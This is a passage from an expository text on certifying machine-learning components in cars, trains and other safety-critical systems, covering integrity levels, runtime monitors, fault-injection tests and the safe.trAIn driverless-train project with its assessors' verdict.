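ISO 26262 recommends methods for conventional software according to the ASIL, but Salay and Czarnecki found that many of them do not apply to learned components. Some organisations are therefore drawing up new lists of methods for machine learning. Others assign the integrity level to a simpler program that can overrule the network.

### From an integrity level to a list of methods

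ISO 26262 and the general standard it builds on, IEC 61508, contain tables with a row for each method and a column for each integrity level. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, for example, has rows on code coverage.

| Coverage measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branches | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
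| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Suppose the train's door software has one decision, which releases the doors if the speed is below 3 km/h and the train is at a platform. One test with a slow train at a platform runs every statement. Branch coverage needs another test in which the doors stay locked, such as a fast train between stations. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the software still passes both tests. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. These include a slow train between stations, where the faulty software would release the doors.

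ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the cross-industry report on AI in safety functions, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It explains why such measures work. Some tests follow the structure of the problem and others follow the structure of the program, and in conventional software the two structures partly correspond. The platform condition, for example, appears in both the requirement and the code. Code that no test has reached therefore points to an untested requirement or to code that no requirement calls for.

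Most networks lack this correspondence. A unit that outputs either zero or a positive number resembles a branch, and a team could demand tests that produce both outcomes for every unit. A modest number of varied images would probably do this. The team could also demand every combination of outcomes, but *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) points out that enumerating execution paths is computationally infeasible for neural networks. Neither measure would show whether the tests had covered a requirement, because no unit stands for "at a platform" or "person in a wheelchair".

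Developers of conventional software can also test the countermeasure for each hazard separately. But if developers add images of wheelchair users to a neural network's training data to reduce one risk, they have to check every other countermeasure again after retraining.

IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a means of correcting faults in a control system, and advises against that use from SIL 2 upwards. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that this advice does not apply to a network performing the normal control function. It proposes treating the network's errors as random failures and giving the network part of the failure budget normally allotted to hardware.

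In continuous operation, SIL 1 allows fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 fewer than $10^{-7}$. If half of this failure budget goes to the network, the rule of three ($3/p$) requires 600,000 hours of failure-free testing for SIL 1 and 60 million hours for SIL 3. A hundred test vehicles running day and night would need about eight months for SIL 1 and almost 70 years for SIL 3, so the proposal is practical only for low integrity levels.

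### New lists for cars

*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, describes a concept for linking ISO/PAS 8800 to the ASILs, which the specification itself does not do. The concept comes from CARIAD employees Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke.

One approach adds three phases to the lifecycle: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. The output of each phase must have defined properties, such as robustness, interpretability and the ability to handle uncertainty. Developers test for these properties, and the component achieves a higher ASIL when the test methods are more effective.

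The grading follows IEC 61508, which assigns a "rigour" to methods. Methods at the lowest rigour have limited objective acceptance criteria or none. The middle grade requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, and the highest requires systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. For a pedestrian detector, a field trial would get the lowest grade, and tests with a coverage target would get the middle one. Almost no methods would get the highest grade, because proofs for large networks exist only for narrow properties such as stability under small pixel changes. A list of methods for ASIL D would therefore have to accept weaker methods than the list for conventional software.

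The ranking also needs evidence, because engineers have decades of experience with which kinds of test find which programming errors but much less with tests for networks. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred will still do so however well its developers measure the rate. CARIAD's concept would therefore also need a maximum error rate for each ASIL, as Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018.

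As evidence, CARIAD quotes two Volkswagen developers who have used the concept. One says it helped his team find and document "white spots" in the data selection. The other says it provides objective release criteria for individual scenarios and reduces the need for late tests in the vehicle. These results are useful to a development team, but the article includes no error rates, no comparison with another project and no independent assessment of whether a component reached its ASIL.

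In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 王 (2026) reports that Chinese and US experts will jointly lead work on a new international standard with quantitative safety indicators for AI in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, names a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key figure for automated driving. Engineers would then divide this rate among AI subsystems and scenarios.

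A manufacturer could test such a rate on the road. The test requires 30,000 hours without an incident, which 100 cars driving ten hours a day would complete in a month. But a million customers who each drive 300 hours a year would have up to 30,000 incidents a year, so the target is acceptable only if nearly all of those incidents are harmless.

ISO is also preparing a multi-part successor to ISO/PAS 8800. ISO (2026) listed the first two parts as proposals in February. Part 2 will contain requirements for AI in general, and ISO intends to put more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning in later parts. Rules for bringing a neural network to ASIL B or D would probably belong in those later parts.

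### Sorting AI by class and use

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways before setting out which methods apply. The first, usage level, describes what the AI does, as in the following car examples.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system | Network that triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making its decisions | Network that diagnoses a worn brake sensor |
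| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | Tool that generates part of a braking function |
| B2 | Helps in development, with no automatic decisions | Tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Influences a safety function indirectly | Cruise control that makes emergency braking more or less frequent |
| D | Cannot influence the safety function | Voice assistant on a separate computer |

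The technology class describes whether safety engineers have suitable standards or methods for the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II they are not, but additional methods can provide the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a network may be in Class I, while the trained model is in Class II or III.

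At level D, ordinary safety concepts are enough for every class, and the AI may continue to learn in operation. At all other levels, the AI may learn only during development, and there is no accepted route for Class III. For Class II, the table requires an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to work out from the rest of the report.

The table helps a team see that a voice assistant and an emergency brake need different treatment, but it does not settle harder cases, such as whether a pedestrian detector belongs in Class II or Class III. That depends on whether additional methods can make the detector safe enough, which is what the developers wanted to find out. The table also does not link its classes to the four SILs.

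TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says in its proposal for a successor that existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. BSI adds that ISO/PAS 8800 was inspired by TR 5469.

The successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect against AI, and for AI as a development tool. Developers will use it together with the safety standard for their own industry. Part 3, which contains examples, was open for comment as a committee draft until 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

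### AI-FSM, an annex to safety management

The Spanish research centre Ikerlan and its partners in the EU project SAFEXPLAIN published *AI-FSM* (2024) without waiting for the new standard. It is an annex to a company's existing functional safety management, the system of plans, responsibilities and reviews that IEC 61508 requires. It adds phases for AI to the V-model lifecycle, so a company that already builds safety systems can keep its procedures for everything else.

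A paper at the software engineering conference PROFES (2025) compared AI-FSM with the machine learning processes of Automotive SPICE, using the project's railway demonstration. It found the two lifecycles highly compatible, with some limitations, but concluded that a comparison must cover the individual practices and the documents they produce as well as the high-level phases.

According to the paper, the project's results validate that AI-FSM is applicable. This means that a team can carry out the steps, not necessarily that the steps make a system safer. The demonstrations were also small. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) announced them as "toy examples" from the car, rail and space sectors.

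### A battery charge estimator and its monitor

In the battery charge estimator that Skoglund and colleagues studied at the Swedish research institute RISE, a simple program takes over part of the safety requirement. Conventional estimators count the charge that flows in and out, measure the voltage at rest and use electrochemical models. The estimate also depends on temperature, age and discharge rate in complicated ways that a neural network can learn from data.

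The dangerous error is an estimate of the charge that is too low. If the network estimates that a full battery is 70 per cent full, the car may continue charging it until it overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment. To prevent this, a conventional program, the monitor, reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. The monitor only has to detect that the battery is approaching a dangerous state, which does not require calculating the charge.

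The researchers treated the estimator as a sensor to divide the safety work between the monitor, under ISO 26262, and the learned component, under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures and measures against them, and the researchers assigned each measure to the monitor or the learned component. The table shows what they assigned to the learned component, with illustrative examples added.

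| Sensor failure | Example during charging | Task left to the learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Signal out of range | A voltage input that no real battery could produce | Check that the system detects invalid inputs and responds properly |
| Offset | An estimate that is always 20 points too low | Compare outputs with expected values for test patterns |
| Stuck at a valid value | An estimate that stays at 60 per cent | Test patterns, and monitoring during operation |
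| Oscillation | An estimate that jumps between 40 and 70 per cent | Monitoring during operation |

All four failures are in the table, so the monitor has not completely removed the learned component's responsibility for any of them. The developers also have to show that the training data are good enough and remain valid as conditions change. For example, data recorded with new cells may not describe a battery that is eight years old.

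### What happened when the inputs were wrong

Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. They used a recurrent network that another research group had trained on six mixed discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell. Recurrent networks process sequences, and this one calculates each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. It performed well at 25 °C.

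The software scales each input to a value between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. One bit gives the sign, the next 11 form the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the other 52 hold its digits. In each run, the researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge cycle and compared the resulting estimates with those from the correct data. They left out the first two bits because faults there could produce numbers so large that the program raised an error. The remaining 62 bits, three inputs and two kinds of fault give 372 combinations.

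Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. Faults in the exponent had much more effect than faults in the digits, where each successive bit had less effect. When bits were fixed at 1, only the last two bits of the exponent, bits 11 and 12, caused large errors, because the eight before them were already 1.

The effect also depended on the battery's charge. Fixing bit 12 at 1 changes an input of 0.8 to 1.6 but leaves 0.4 correct, while fixing bit 11 at 1 changes 0.4 to 1.6 and leaves 0.8 correct. The voltage input falls as the battery empties, and a fault in its bit 11 had a large effect only below about 44 per cent charge, so a test at 80 per cent would have missed it.

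Fixing the temperature input's bits at 0 changed the data more than the same fault did for the other inputs, but it changed the network's estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature little weight, at least in these data. An engineer could not have predicted this from the inputs alone, which is a good reason to inject faults into a learned component even if the sensors' failure modes are well known.

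The researchers conclude that the monitor needs to detect faults of this kind. One line of conventional code in front of the network could catch some of them by rejecting inputs outside the scaled range, such as 1.6. But if bit 11 is fixed at 0, a voltage input of 0.8 becomes 0.2, an ordinary value that the check would accept. A low voltage normally indicates an emptier battery, so this fault could lead to the dangerous underestimate.

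The monitor also reads voltage. If it uses the same sensor as the network, it receives the same false value, and its voltage check does not trigger. It would then depend on temperature alone, which may rise only after the damage has begun. A second voltage sensor would remove this shared weakness at little cost.

Skoglund and colleagues did not include the monitor in the experiment and leave its effectiveness to future work. They used only discharge cycles, although the most severe hazard arises during charging, and set no limit for acceptable error. The results show that the network is sensitive to sensor faults, but not that the complete system is safe.

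### When a monitor can carry the safety requirement

The monitor pattern is appealing because engineers already know how to develop a short program, such as a monitor, to ASIL D. If the monitor prevents every dangerous outcome, the network only affects how well the car performs. Skoglund and colleagues emphasise that this works only if the monitor can intervene in all failure modes of the complex component, here the network. Otherwise, the monitor and the network share responsibility for safety, and the network keeps some safety requirements.

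How much it keeps is easy to calculate. If the network fails dangerously $\lambda$ times per hour and the monitor catches a share $c$ of these failures, the remaining rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{remaining}} = (1 - c)\,\lambda$$

If the target is $10^{-8}$ failures per hour and a monitor catches 99 per cent of the network's failures, the network may fail at up to $10^{-6}$ per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes three million hours of testing instead of 300 million, but that is still about 340 years for one vehicle. Such a test becomes unnecessary only if the monitor misses almost no failures.

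ISO 26262 applies similar logic when developers divide a requirement between independent components. They can split an ASIL D requirement into D and no ASIL, C and A, or B and B. A network without an ASIL therefore needs a monitor developed to ASIL D. With an ASIL B monitor, the network would have to reach ASIL B too, and the developers would again face the question that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open.

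The battery suits the pattern because the danger depends on quantities that a cheap sensor can measure. A program can compare a cell's voltage with a fixed limit without using anything the network learned. There is also a safe response, which is to stop charging. Engineers still have to set the limits so that charging stops early enough, since a battery that is already overheating may keep overheating after the current stops. TR 5469 makes it a general condition for monitors that the system can still reach a safe state when the monitor intervenes.

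### The missing check for pedestrians

For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding check would have to establish whether a person is in front of the car, which is the task that required a network. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests a simpler substitute in a driving simulator. Its monitor checks the detector's own output against the rule that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames.

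The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without any sign of trouble in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one failure, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector stopped reporting a pedestrian it had already found. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time and raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

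A monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures could still miss a fifth of all failures, at 95 per cent confidence. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang describe a failure as an output that breaks the monitor's own rule, and a correctly programmed monitor catches every such output by definition.

In the two failures it missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not report a statue where there is really a pedestrian. A program can check this rule in a simulator because it can look up what is really there. A car on the road has no such source, which is why it needs the detector. The original rule also doesn't cover a person the detector never finds, because it applies only after the detector has classified something as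 a pedestrian.

Yang and Wang suggest that their monitor, rated for example at ASIL B, could support a detector in an ASIL D function. Under the decomposition rules of ISO 26262, the detector would then also need ASIL B. The monitor also depends on the detector's output, which makes it hard to argue that the two are independent.

TR 5469 allows developers to train a second network as the monitor if they can justify its independence. But they then have to assure two learned components, and both may fail on the same unusual pedestrian.

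A laser scanner that stops the car for any solid object would be an independent check, and it works well at low speed. A shuttle travelling at 10 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops in about 1.3 metres, so its monitor can stop it for anything within 3 metres. At 50 km/h, the same braking takes 32 metres. A car that stopped for every object within 32 metres, including people waiting on the pavement and parked cars around a bend, would hardly get through a city. The monitor could ignore objects beside the road, but it would then have to predict which people on the pavement were about to step into the road.

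## Approving learned components in trains, spacecraft and ships

A monitor that stops for every solid object is even less practical on a main line than in a city car, because trains take so long to stop. At 120 km/h, a train braking at 1 metre per second squared travels about 560 metres before it stops. The German research project safe.trAIn tried to hand the driver's task of watching the track ahead to learned components on a driverless regional train, under the railway's existing approval rules. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, and its partners included professional safety assessors. Nobody approved the resulting system for service, but the assessors described what it lacked.

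### How a railway function gets approved

In the European Union, anyone who introduces new technology on the railway must first decide whether the change is "significant". If it is, they follow a prescribed risk management process and an independent body assesses their evidence, as Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas explain in *Redefining rail systems verification and validation* (2022). Three standards supply the detail: EN 50126 describes the lifecycle, a V-model with 12 stages; EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic systems; and EN 50716, which replaced the EN 50128 cited in older papers, covers software.

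Under the regulation, engineers can show that a risk is tolerable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The regulation sets fixed targets for explicit estimates. If a failure could directly kill many people, as when a train loses its brakes, a rate of $10^{-9}$ per operating hour is low enough. If it would typically affect very few people, as when one door unlocks unnoticed, the limit is $10^{-7}$ per operating hour.

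Engineers cannot show by testing that software meets such low failure rates, so they apply the development methods listed for the corresponding safety integrity level (SIL). Bearfield and colleagues point out that no one has clearly proved a link between these methods and the failure rate achieved.

EN 50716's list of methods rates AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4. It makes no recommendation either way for "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. This is broader than the advice against AI in IEC 61508.

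EN 50716 lists machine learning as "not recommended" but does not ban it. According to Röhrig (2025) in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final project report of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, a developer who uses it must justify the choice for the specific application and account for many other requirements of EN 50716 that a learned component cannot meet. Measures from TR 5469 or ISO/PAS 8800 can help, but the developer has to show in each case that they are effective enough for the SIL. EN 50126 and EN 50129 apply unchanged to the train as a whole.

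### How many obstacles may a train miss?

Train drivers have always watched for obstacles, so no technical standard specifies how well a machine must detect them. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. Röhrig adds that criteria from driver assistance in cars or from EASA's guidance do not transfer directly to a system that fully replaces the driver.

The project therefore took the human driver as its reference. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a conference talk by a Siemens engineer, gives the target as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 1 per cent:

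$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\text{missed obstacles}}{\text{missed obstacles} + \text{detected obstacles}} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

By the rule of three, about 300 independent encounters without a miss would support this figure, which is far less testing than the millions of hours that per-hour targets require. But regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so developers have to stage or simulate most of the encounters.

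With a 1 per cent PFD, the hourly rate of missed obstacles depends on how often obstacles appear. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, the detector misses one per million hours, which is within the range for SIL 1. On a line where people cross the tracks ten times as often, the same detector would miss one per 100,000 hours and would not qualify even for SIL 1.

The human reference is also uncertain. According to Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict requirements for the machine. A study of railway accidents found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility. The first figure is a rate of human error, while the second also depends on stopping distance, because a driver or a machine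 may see a person and still be unable to stop. A detector that found 99 per cent of people, but only at 50 metres, would meet the PFD target yet prevent hardly any collisions at full speed.

The target must therefore specify a distance, and safe.trAIn required detection at 600 metres. It must also limit false alarms, because a system that reports an obstacle everywhere has a recall of 100 per cent. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal, alongside detecting people and dangerous objects.

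### The safe.trAIn development process

Siemens led the 16 partners, which included three TÜV assessment companies, the Fraunhofer research institutes and the German standards body DIN. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes their process. MLOps is the practice of developing and operating machine learning in one continuous cycle. The process joins three lifecycles, with nine stages for engineering the train, four for data and learning, and six for safety. The nine engineering stages correspond to the 12 stages of EN 50126, except for manufacture and decommissioning, which learning does not change.

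| EASA's W-shaped process | safe.trAIn |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | Domain analysis with the ODD, system specification, architecture |
| Data management | Data preparation |
| Learning process management | Model design |
| Training | Model training |
| Learning process verification | Model verification |
| Implementation | No separate stage; part of hardware and software integration |
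| Inference model verification | Tests with the target hardware, including computing time |
| Integration | Integration with other software, virtual test field, hardware tests, field test |
| Safety assessment, outside the W | Hazard analysis, failure analysis, safety concept, safety case, independent assessment, monitoring |

Zeller and colleagues criticised the 2021 version of EASA's W for not explaining how to connect the learning process with aircraft development and safety assessment. Their own process makes these connections explicit. For example, the hazard analysis uses the ODD, and the results of model verification go into the safety case. For the learning stages, they drew on earlier work such as AMLAS, a safety process from the University of York.

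The failure analysis covers functional insufficiencies as well as faults. The plan includes a two-part field test after tests in simulation and with real hardware. The system first runs in "shadow mode", where it monitors the track and records its decisions while somebody else drives. It controls the train only after this stage. The process continues during operation, when monitoring supplies data for new versions of the model.

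The project got only as far as simulation. According to DIN's *safe train*, the partners developed the driverless system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field, which simulates prepared scenarios for the software.

DIN DKE SPEC 99004, one of the project's two published specifications, defines "ODD" for railways in terms of the conditions in which an AI system is designed to function. Fraunhofer IKS quotes the definition in *Safe.trAIn*. It is closer to EASA's meaning of "ODD" than to the car industry's.

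### Twenty-two concerns instead of a specification

For the safety argument, the partners listed 22 known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels, and set out to show that each was under control. In this method, called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a team first selects the concerns that apply, then divides each into concrete goals. For each goal, it writes a requirement that is either met or not met, and keeps measuring and improving until it is met.

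In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) apply the method to the train's track detector, a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The train needs this information to distinguish a person on the rails from one on a footpath.

Take inaccurate labels. One annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed, so the first goal is a labelling process with clear rules and tested staff. For the second, inspectors check a set percentage of the labels, and developers measure how much label errors matter. They train the same model twice, on accurate labels and on deliberately damaged ones, and require that

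$$|P(F_{\text{accurate}}) - P(F_{\text{inaccurate}})| \le \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the model's score on a separate, accurately labelled test set. A third goal covers software that searches for suspicious labels. The experiment with damaged labels is informative only if the damage resembles the real errors. If annotators regularly stop marking the track at 300 metres, a test with random errors will not show what that does to the network.

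Accidents are too rare to supply enough real images, so synthetic ones are needed too. Schnitzer and colleagues require the network to score similarly on both. Similar scores could be a coincidence of the chosen data sets, so they also compare the network's internal activity on real and synthetic images. If its units respond very differently, the synthetic images are suspect.

For robustness, the score must reach a minimum $v_i$ under every listed condition $i$:

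$$P(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for all } i$$

The conditions include sensor noise, poor light, weather, partly hidden tracks and dirt on the lens. Developers create most of this data by altering real images. They also have to search for conditions that nobody listed. The team excluded deliberate attacks on the network after a risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely, and a group of experts has to approve that reasoning.

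Schnitzer and colleagues leave every threshold as a symbol, for experts to fill in. Even with good thresholds, the proposed score could hide a dangerous failure. It is the mean intersection over union of the marked pixels and the true track. On a straight, level line, the track gets narrower in the image with distance, and each metre of it also takes up less height. If the nearest visible point is $d_0$ away, the share of track pixels that lie beyond a distance $d$ is

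$$\left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^2$$

With $d_0$ at 10 metres, the part of the track beyond 100 metres makes up only 1 per cent of the track's pixels. A detector that missed all track beyond 100 metres could therefore score 0.99, although the train needs 560 metres to stop. Separate minimum scores for near and distant track would reveal this failure.

### Four concerns that the project could not resolve

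Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, went through all 22 concerns at the end of the project.

| Result | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Technical methods exist | Over- and underfitting, explainability, robustness, data bias, labels, data representation, data splitting |
| Reviews and documents can provide the evidence | ODD, performance requirements, development documents, transparency, data sources, understanding of the data, model design |
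| Established integration practice, hardware tests or field tests can provide it | Integration, hardware, operational data |
| Not demonstrated | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

The four unresolved concerns have different causes. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had adequately shown synthetic data to be close enough to real data. They lacked a way to find corner cases within the ODD and a reliable detector for unfamiliar situations in operation. The project did not address the uncertainty of the model's outputs. Methods exist for detecting data drift, a gradual change in the camera images, but nobody had applied them to this train.

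These gaps also weaken some of the results in the first row. Developers test robustness mainly with altered images, so they can't rely on a good result in artificial fog until they have shown that the fog is realistic enough. The project did not manage to show that synthetic data is realistic enough.

Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift, a change in what the right answer is, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. Their argument holds for people but not for new kinds of objects, which appear on the tracks during the decades a train is in service. E-scooters, for example, were rare in German cities before 2019. The detector has to find such objects whether a team classifies them as concept drift or data drift.

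Explainability is in the first row, but the evidence for it was hard to interpret. In one test Zeller describes, researchers checked whether the network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". Both mattered for the class "obstacle" in one layer, with identical scores. Zeller concludes that the network responds to a context common to both. If that context is the rails rather than the person, the network has a weakness. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores or setting thresholds for them.

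### What the assessors found

TÜV Rheinland led the work on requirements for the safety case, followed the development and assessed an example safety case. TÜV NORD also helped to define the criteria and judged the result. This gave the developers early feedback, but an approval would still need an independent assessment, because these assessors were partners in the project and had helped to write the criteria. They also had little time, because missing test data delayed the final safety case until near the end of the project, despite a three-month extension.

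Their verdict on the system was negative. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, it did not reach the required 600-metre range. Röhrig reports that its detection performance was not yet sufficient and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. The criticisms included the choice of thresholds, the number and representativeness of the tests, and the use of images highlighting the parts of an input that most influence a network's output, which people can interpret differently.

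If the system first detected a person at 300 metres, a train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared would still be going at about 81 km/h when it reached them. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at 88 km/h or less, even with no delay before braking.

The architecture was another weak point. Zeller's design combines cameras with laser scanners, and learned detectors with a conventional one, so that each can compensate for the others' mistakes. Röhrig writes that the project considered such dissimilar paths but did not implement them, and that it remained unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance.

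Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analysed a more redundant obstacle detector for slow driverless freight trains, with three independent modules of two channels each. They concluded that high confidence in such a detector is possible despite the uncertainties of machine learning. As with BMW's three sensors, the result depends on the modules failing independently, but fog could affect all of them at once.

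The project also did not examine whether its software tools were fit for safety work. TÜV NORD explains that this matters more than in conventional development, because a training tool produces the function and a fault in that tool is hard to find in the finished network.

The project added a useful extra chapter to the safety case, called "section 2½". Under EN 50129, section 2 of the technical report shows that the system works correctly, and section 3 deals with the effects of faults. Neither covers a network that overlooks a person while all its hardware is working. The new section covers such uncertainties, especially dangerous errors that testers found and developers could not remove without unwanted side effects. An assessor will see these errors there, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

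Both TÜV companies expect assessors to check less against rules and rely more on their own judgement of each case. This makes approval harder to predict. For example, one expert may accept 5,000 simulated encounters as representative, while another may ask for real ones. Röhrig considers the project's basic method promising if developers apply it more completely and precisely, but sees no way yet to standardise it for other uses.

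The assessors' reports on safe.trAIn indicate that the partners demonstrated a way to organise the work and the evidence, but that the evidence itself was insufficient. Fraunhofer IKS makes a stronger claim, writing that the project "has demonstrated" how to develop and validate trustworthy AI functions for railways.

### Dividing the ODD into small pieces

In their review of rail safety arguments, Thomas and Conrad suggest partly addressing the missing link between requirements and tests by dividing the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", an idea that Schleiss and colleagues introduced in 2022. One micro-ODD might be a straight track in light rain at dusk. Each would have its own requirement, tests and share of the training data. Researchers could then try to identify which parts of the network help meet each requirement, which would restore some traceability.

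Developers could see from a failed test exactly which conditions need work. But supporting a PFD of 1 per cent in each of 1,000 micro-ODDs would take about 300,000 encounters in total. Thomas and Conrad also acknowledge that micro-ODDs do not solve the problem of measuring code coverage for a network.

With such measures, they expect a learned component to reach basic integrity or perhaps an initial SIL. Any higher integrity would have to come from the architecture, for example from a conventional checker beside the network. This would fit EN 50716 quite well, since the standard advises against machine learning at every grade except basic integrity. But a conventional check for pedestrians is still missing.

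They also recommend writing the safety case during development and recording how uncertain each argument is. The safe.trAIn developers could then have seen early that the argument for synthetic data was weak, and perhaps spent more of their effort collecting real images.

### SACRED and the hazards outside the cab

A safety argument can only cover the hazards that somebody has identified. SACRED, a method from the University of York with support from Siemens Mobility, is meant to find them before anyone builds the system. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, developed it with a hypothetical driverless version of the Berlin S-Bahn in mind. It has seven steps:

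1. Turn the idea into a model of the operating environment and choose a critical scenario.
2. Identify hazards from this model and from earlier systems, and label each as physical or digital.
3. Check the hazards with the people who do the job today, or against incident reports, and work out the best responses.
4. Rank the hazards. If step 3 revealed new ones, update the model and repeat steps 2 and 3.
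5. Plan what happens if the system fails to detect a hazard or to respond.
6. Compare the planned system with the technology that is available.
7. Write a "safe operating concept" with the limits within which the train may run.

A tree across the rails would be a physical hazard. If the tree were missing from the computer's picture of the surroundings, that would be a digital hazard. Hunter and colleagues have published an outline of the method, but they leave the details of this distinction to later work and give no results from a real system.

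For their next paper, *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025), they interviewed eight current and former railway workers recruited through the British train drivers' union ASLEF. The participants welcomed assistance systems but did not think the railway was ready to run without drivers. Two of them said that a car driver can react to signals as they come, but a train driver has to know where the signals and level crossings are kilometres in advance. Drivers typically need 13 to 18 months to learn their first route. Eight people recruited through a drivers' union do not represent the whole industry, but their account of the job shows that an obstacle detector would replace only part of what a driver does.

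One participant alluded to the fatal 2020 derailment near Stonehaven, Scotland, when a train hit debris washed onto the track because of a faulty drainage system. Hunter and colleagues think it would have been impractical to detect the debris early at that location. A hazard analysis limited to the cab would have focused on improving the camera and missed the effective measure, which was a working drain.

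SACRED uses an operational domain model instead of an ODD. With an ODD, engineers ask whether the train can operate in rain, in the dark, and in both together, so the number of combinations grows quickly. The operational domain model keeps the list short by making "rain" and "dark" separate requirements, but developers would still need to test combinations later, such as Hawkins's partly hidden stop sign in fog and low light.

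### Faults that the V-model already had

Some of these difficulties have nothing to do with learning. Bearfield and colleagues criticised the railway's V lifecycle without discussing AI. The V assumes that one authority controls the whole design, that the work happens in a fixed order, and that everyone understands the requirements. In practice, suppliers develop subsystems separately, often before a railway has ordered them. A subsystem may come with a SIL certificate, although the SIL should apply to a function of the complete train in its actual use.

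One example is a signalling failure on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in 2017. After a software reset, the system stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to several trains. The restrictions were meant to give people at seven level crossings enough warning of approaching trains. The signallers' screen still showed the restrictions as active.

The supplier had adapted the software from a product used in Spain, where track maintenance staff operated it instead of signallers. Much of the safety documentation also came from another project. The system kept the restrictions in memory that a reset erased, although engineers on the other project had already used permanent memory. The failure of a single server disabled both the upload and the display signallers needed to check it.

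Bearfield and colleagues propose a lifecycle called STAIRCASE, in which the supplier must present an outline safety case before the customer signs the contract. They argue that an early review would probably have caught the Cambrian fault. That is plausible, but they made the argument knowing what the fault was, and they have not yet tested the method on a real project.

The comparison helps to separate the V-model's own faults from those that learning adds.

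| Problem | Conventional software on the Cambrian line | What a learned component adds |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirements | Engineers could have written down what must survive a reset | Nobody can completely describe what a person on the track looks like |
| Reuse in a new setting | Software and documents came from other projects | Training images from one line may not represent another |
| Lack of independence | One server failure disabled two functions | Separate networks may fail on the same unusual image |
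| Correcting a known fault | Store the restrictions in permanent memory | Retraining may correct one error and cause another |

Better contracts and earlier reviews could help with the first three problems for either kind of software. They would not help with the last problem, which is the reason safe.trAIn needed a section 2½. A railway that fixed every problem in Bearfield and colleagues' critique would still have to decide what to do about errors that its developers know about but cannot reliably remove.

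### Slower trains and empty carriages

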